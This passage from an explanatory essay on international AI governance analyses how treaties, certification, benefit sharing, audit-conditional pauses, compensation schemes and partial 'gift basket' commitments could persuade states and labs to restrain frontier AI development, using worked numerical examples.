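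This favours simple AI rules, such as requiring every lab to wait the same length of time before using a new model in its own research. But a common rule may preserve the leader's advantage, and Finke notes that states' incentives to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the leader and the next state.

Parties can also choose their own conditions. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) let people promise to contribute if at least a certain number of others did. People who could make these promises contributed more than people who could only give unconditionally. In the ten-party example, if everyone promises to hold back only if all ten do, nobody gains by refusing, because one refusal releases the rest. If everyone promises to hold back as long as at least nine do, a single party can refuse and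 get 9 while the others still hold back.

Anthropic's promise to delay if all its close competitors are careful is an "all or nothing" condition of this sort. It would be more powerful if those competitors made matching promises. But the experiment's rules guaranteed that people kept their promises, while a lab would have to find out whether its rivals had stopped.

### Certification and market access

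*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and co-authors for an International AI Organization. The organization would certify states whose rules met international standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

Suppose a state earns 100 a year from selling AI abroad and would lose 20 by adopting the standards. It gains by joining once certified states buy more than a fifth of those exports. The sales it would lose by staying out grow with membership, so the organisation could spread quickly after a slow start. Trager and co-authors drew some evidence for relying on trade from research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and have enforcement mechanisms.

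The first members would have the hardest time. If they had no frontier labs of their own, they would have to give up the best American and Chinese models to pressure the countries that make them. They would also risk retaliation of the kind Trump threatened in 2025 against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The proposal looks much stronger if the United States or China joins early. It covers only civilian AI, so even complete success would leave out military projects.

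### Sharing the benefits of AI

Benefit sharing can keep parties in by rewarding them. Dennis and co-authors (2025) suggest that giving other states access to AI resources and technology could also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss this work.

This could bring in smaller states for less than their restraint is worth to the leaders. In the earlier example with two leaders and eight smaller parties, each smaller party lost 0.5 by holding back and gained only 0.25 from its own restraint, so a reward slightly above 0.25 would win it over. The two leaders would together give up a little more than 2 to reward all eight, and each leader would gain 2 from the smaller parties' restraint. But the rewards would not restrain the leaders themselves.

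Rewards give more leverage when they can be withdrawn. If a lab hosts a model for a partner country, it can cut off access when the partner breaks the agreement. Once it has handed over the model's weights or a shipment of chips, it has much less leverage, and the partner may be able to use what it received to race.

A reward is also worth only as much as it adds to what outsiders can get elsewhere. China backs a World AI Cooperation Organization that emphasises development and wide access. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts this approach with clubs of like-minded states and finds that it accepts weak common rules in exchange for broad membership. On the paper's scales, China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative scores the maximum of 1 for breadth but only 1 out of 5 for formal structure, while the EU's AI Act scores 0.33 and 5. If a state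 can get a benefit worth 1 from an organisation that requires no restraint, a pact in the ten-party example would have to offer 3.5 instead of 2.5.

The countries behind the Pax Silica Declaration have started to build a valuable club, because they could deny outsiders a secure supply of chips and minerals. So far they have linked this access to trusted supply chains, not to limits on AI development. They could add a testing requirement, but some members might then prefer a supplier without one. The coalition also leaves out China, whose restraint would matter more than almost any member's.

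*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together, sharing the costs, the decisions and the results. The partners could withdraw, so the United States would have a reason to keep them satisfied and would find it harder to make a very risky decision alone. Allies might reasonably ask for guarantees before joining, because Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. China would still be outside, and a stronger allied project could give it more reason to race.

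### Treaties that could halt development

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which the condition is the result of a safety audit, not the number of states that join. Government AI safety institutes would audit models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and a state would have to pause development of any model the institutes found unacceptably risky.

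A treaty that requires a pause only if an audit fails can attract states that disagree about the danger. A government that puts the chance of a failed audit at 5 per cent and the loss from a pause at 20 units has an expected loss of 1 unit from signing. A more worried government expects the same treaty to prevent a catastrophe. Both can sign because each expects the audits to confirm its view.

The arrangement depends heavily on the institutes that audit the models. Each may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the US institute could decide whether to stop an American lab while China had to trust its judgement. The British institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would need both the United States and China. They consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising ways to attract members,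 but their list of treaty provisions includes neither, so it doesn't specify what would persuade a reluctant government to join.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, takes a much harsher approach to outsiders. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, less than developers used for several models available in 2025. Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project's computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

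The exit terms would strongly discourage leaving. A state would have to give 12 months' notice (Finke recommends four) and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it left. If the other parties could enforce these terms, a state that left to race would have little hardware to do it with. MIRI acknowledges that enforcement would be difficult. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

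These penalties might work against a small state that buys its chips from members. They would be far less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and their own chip industry or designers. The draft also gives both countries a veto in its governing council, and surprise inspections need the council's consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on the fear of a renewed race, as in the two-party models of restraint.

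MIRI acknowledges that its plan gives up several things, including useful AI capabilities, the American lead and some secrecy, but argues that a narrower deal wouldn't last. In 2025, it estimated that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Even a couple of years could be valuable for safety research.

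### Paying rivals to cooperate

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a matchmaker meant to work without coercion. It would help rival labs find deals to share computing power, data or discoveries, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the fees on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

Labs would use the matchmaker if its fee was lower than both the gain from the deal and the expense of arranging it themselves. Suppose two labs together gain 20 from each yearly deal, pay a fee of 4, and split both equally, so each ends up with 8. A lab that bypassed the matchmaker once would save 2, its share of the fee. If the matchmaker then excluded it, it would lose 8 a year, so a discount factor of 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2, is enough to deter it.

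The mechanism doesn't need every lab to take part, and even one deal pays for some safety research. But no lab has to slow down, and the deals make AI arrive sooner. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the extra danger each deal creates. If that danger were valued at 25, the fee would exceed the labs' total gain of 20 and they would make no deals through the matchmaker, so the scheme raises no money when the danger is greatest. Kapelko also proves that if too much of the funded research also speeds up AI capabilities, arranging more deals can't fix the problem. Research on how models work internally often advances both safety and capabilities.

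Parties could also compensate each other directly. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, model two firms that do best if they choose different technologies, one of which is more profitable. They can agree in advance that whoever takes the better one will compensate the other, but the commitment forms only if both accept it. In one version, the better technology brings in 5 and the other 1, and arranging the agreement costs each firm 0.5. A payment of 2 then leaves each with 2.5, compared with 2 each if both choose the better technology.

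An outside institution can split a limited budget between rewarding firms for joining an agreement and enforcing it, either by rewarding firms that comply or by punishing those that don't. Ogbo and colleagues simulated this in two games and conclude that rewards work better than punishments. The advantage reached 31 percentage points in one game, but in the other, where the better technology was more valuable, punishments often did slightly better. Spending more of the budget on getting firms to join helped in some settings and hurt in others. The simulated firms copy their more successful neighbours, so the results are weak evidence about a handful of labs that can plan ahead.

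Governments could agree on compensation before anyone knows which of them will have to pause a model. Labs would find this harder, because if one paid another to stay out of frontier development, they would be dividing up a market, which American antitrust law treats about as severely as price-fixing.

### Going ahead without the holdout

A holdout's power depends on what the others can do without it. If all ten parties must sign, the last one can demand up to 6.5 from each of the other nine, or 58.5 in total. If the nine can go ahead alone and get 5.5 each, its signature adds only 1 to each of them, so it can demand at most 9 in total. It would still need at least 2.5 to join, because it gets 9 outside the agreement and 6.5 inside, so a deal is possible with any transfer between 2.5 and 9.

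Some countries can commit to more than others without breaking up a larger meeting. Before the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul, the United States proposed that smaller groups make stronger commitments than those in the communiqué, which every participant had to accept. More than 30 countries joined at least one of the resulting 14 statements, known as "gift baskets". One group of 19 promised to act against nuclear smuggling, and four countries agreed to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium in making medical isotopes.

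The method can achieve more than a weak text that everyone signs. Suppose all ten parties would accept a fifth of the full restraint, which gives them 1.3 each and 13 in total. If five of them adopted full restraint instead, they would get 1.5 each and the outsiders 5 each, for a total of 32.5. The five would need a club benefit to keep any of them from leaving, and they would have to tolerate outsiders doing much better. Some countries also complained that nobody had given them a chance to sign the gift baskets, and critics thought these smaller statements drew attention away from the common one.

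For AI, this method would suit incident reporting much better than a strict pace limit.

Britain will face this choice in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

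The G20 includes the governments of nearly all the leading labs, but it normally decides by consensus, and Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI makes a strong common text unlikely. The other members have gone ahead without the United States before, when they adopted a declaration at the Johannesburg summit it boycotted in November 2025. Britain could divide the compact into separate commitments and let each country sign those it accepts. But a disclosure agreement without the United States would not cover most of the important incidents unless American labs reported them voluntarily or had to report them to sell their models in the member countries.

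Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for those principles could somewhat reduce Britain's leverage. If Britain already required incident reports from every company selling advanced AI there, it could offer to share some of the information with other countries in return for similar laws, and it could start without the agreement of the whole G20.
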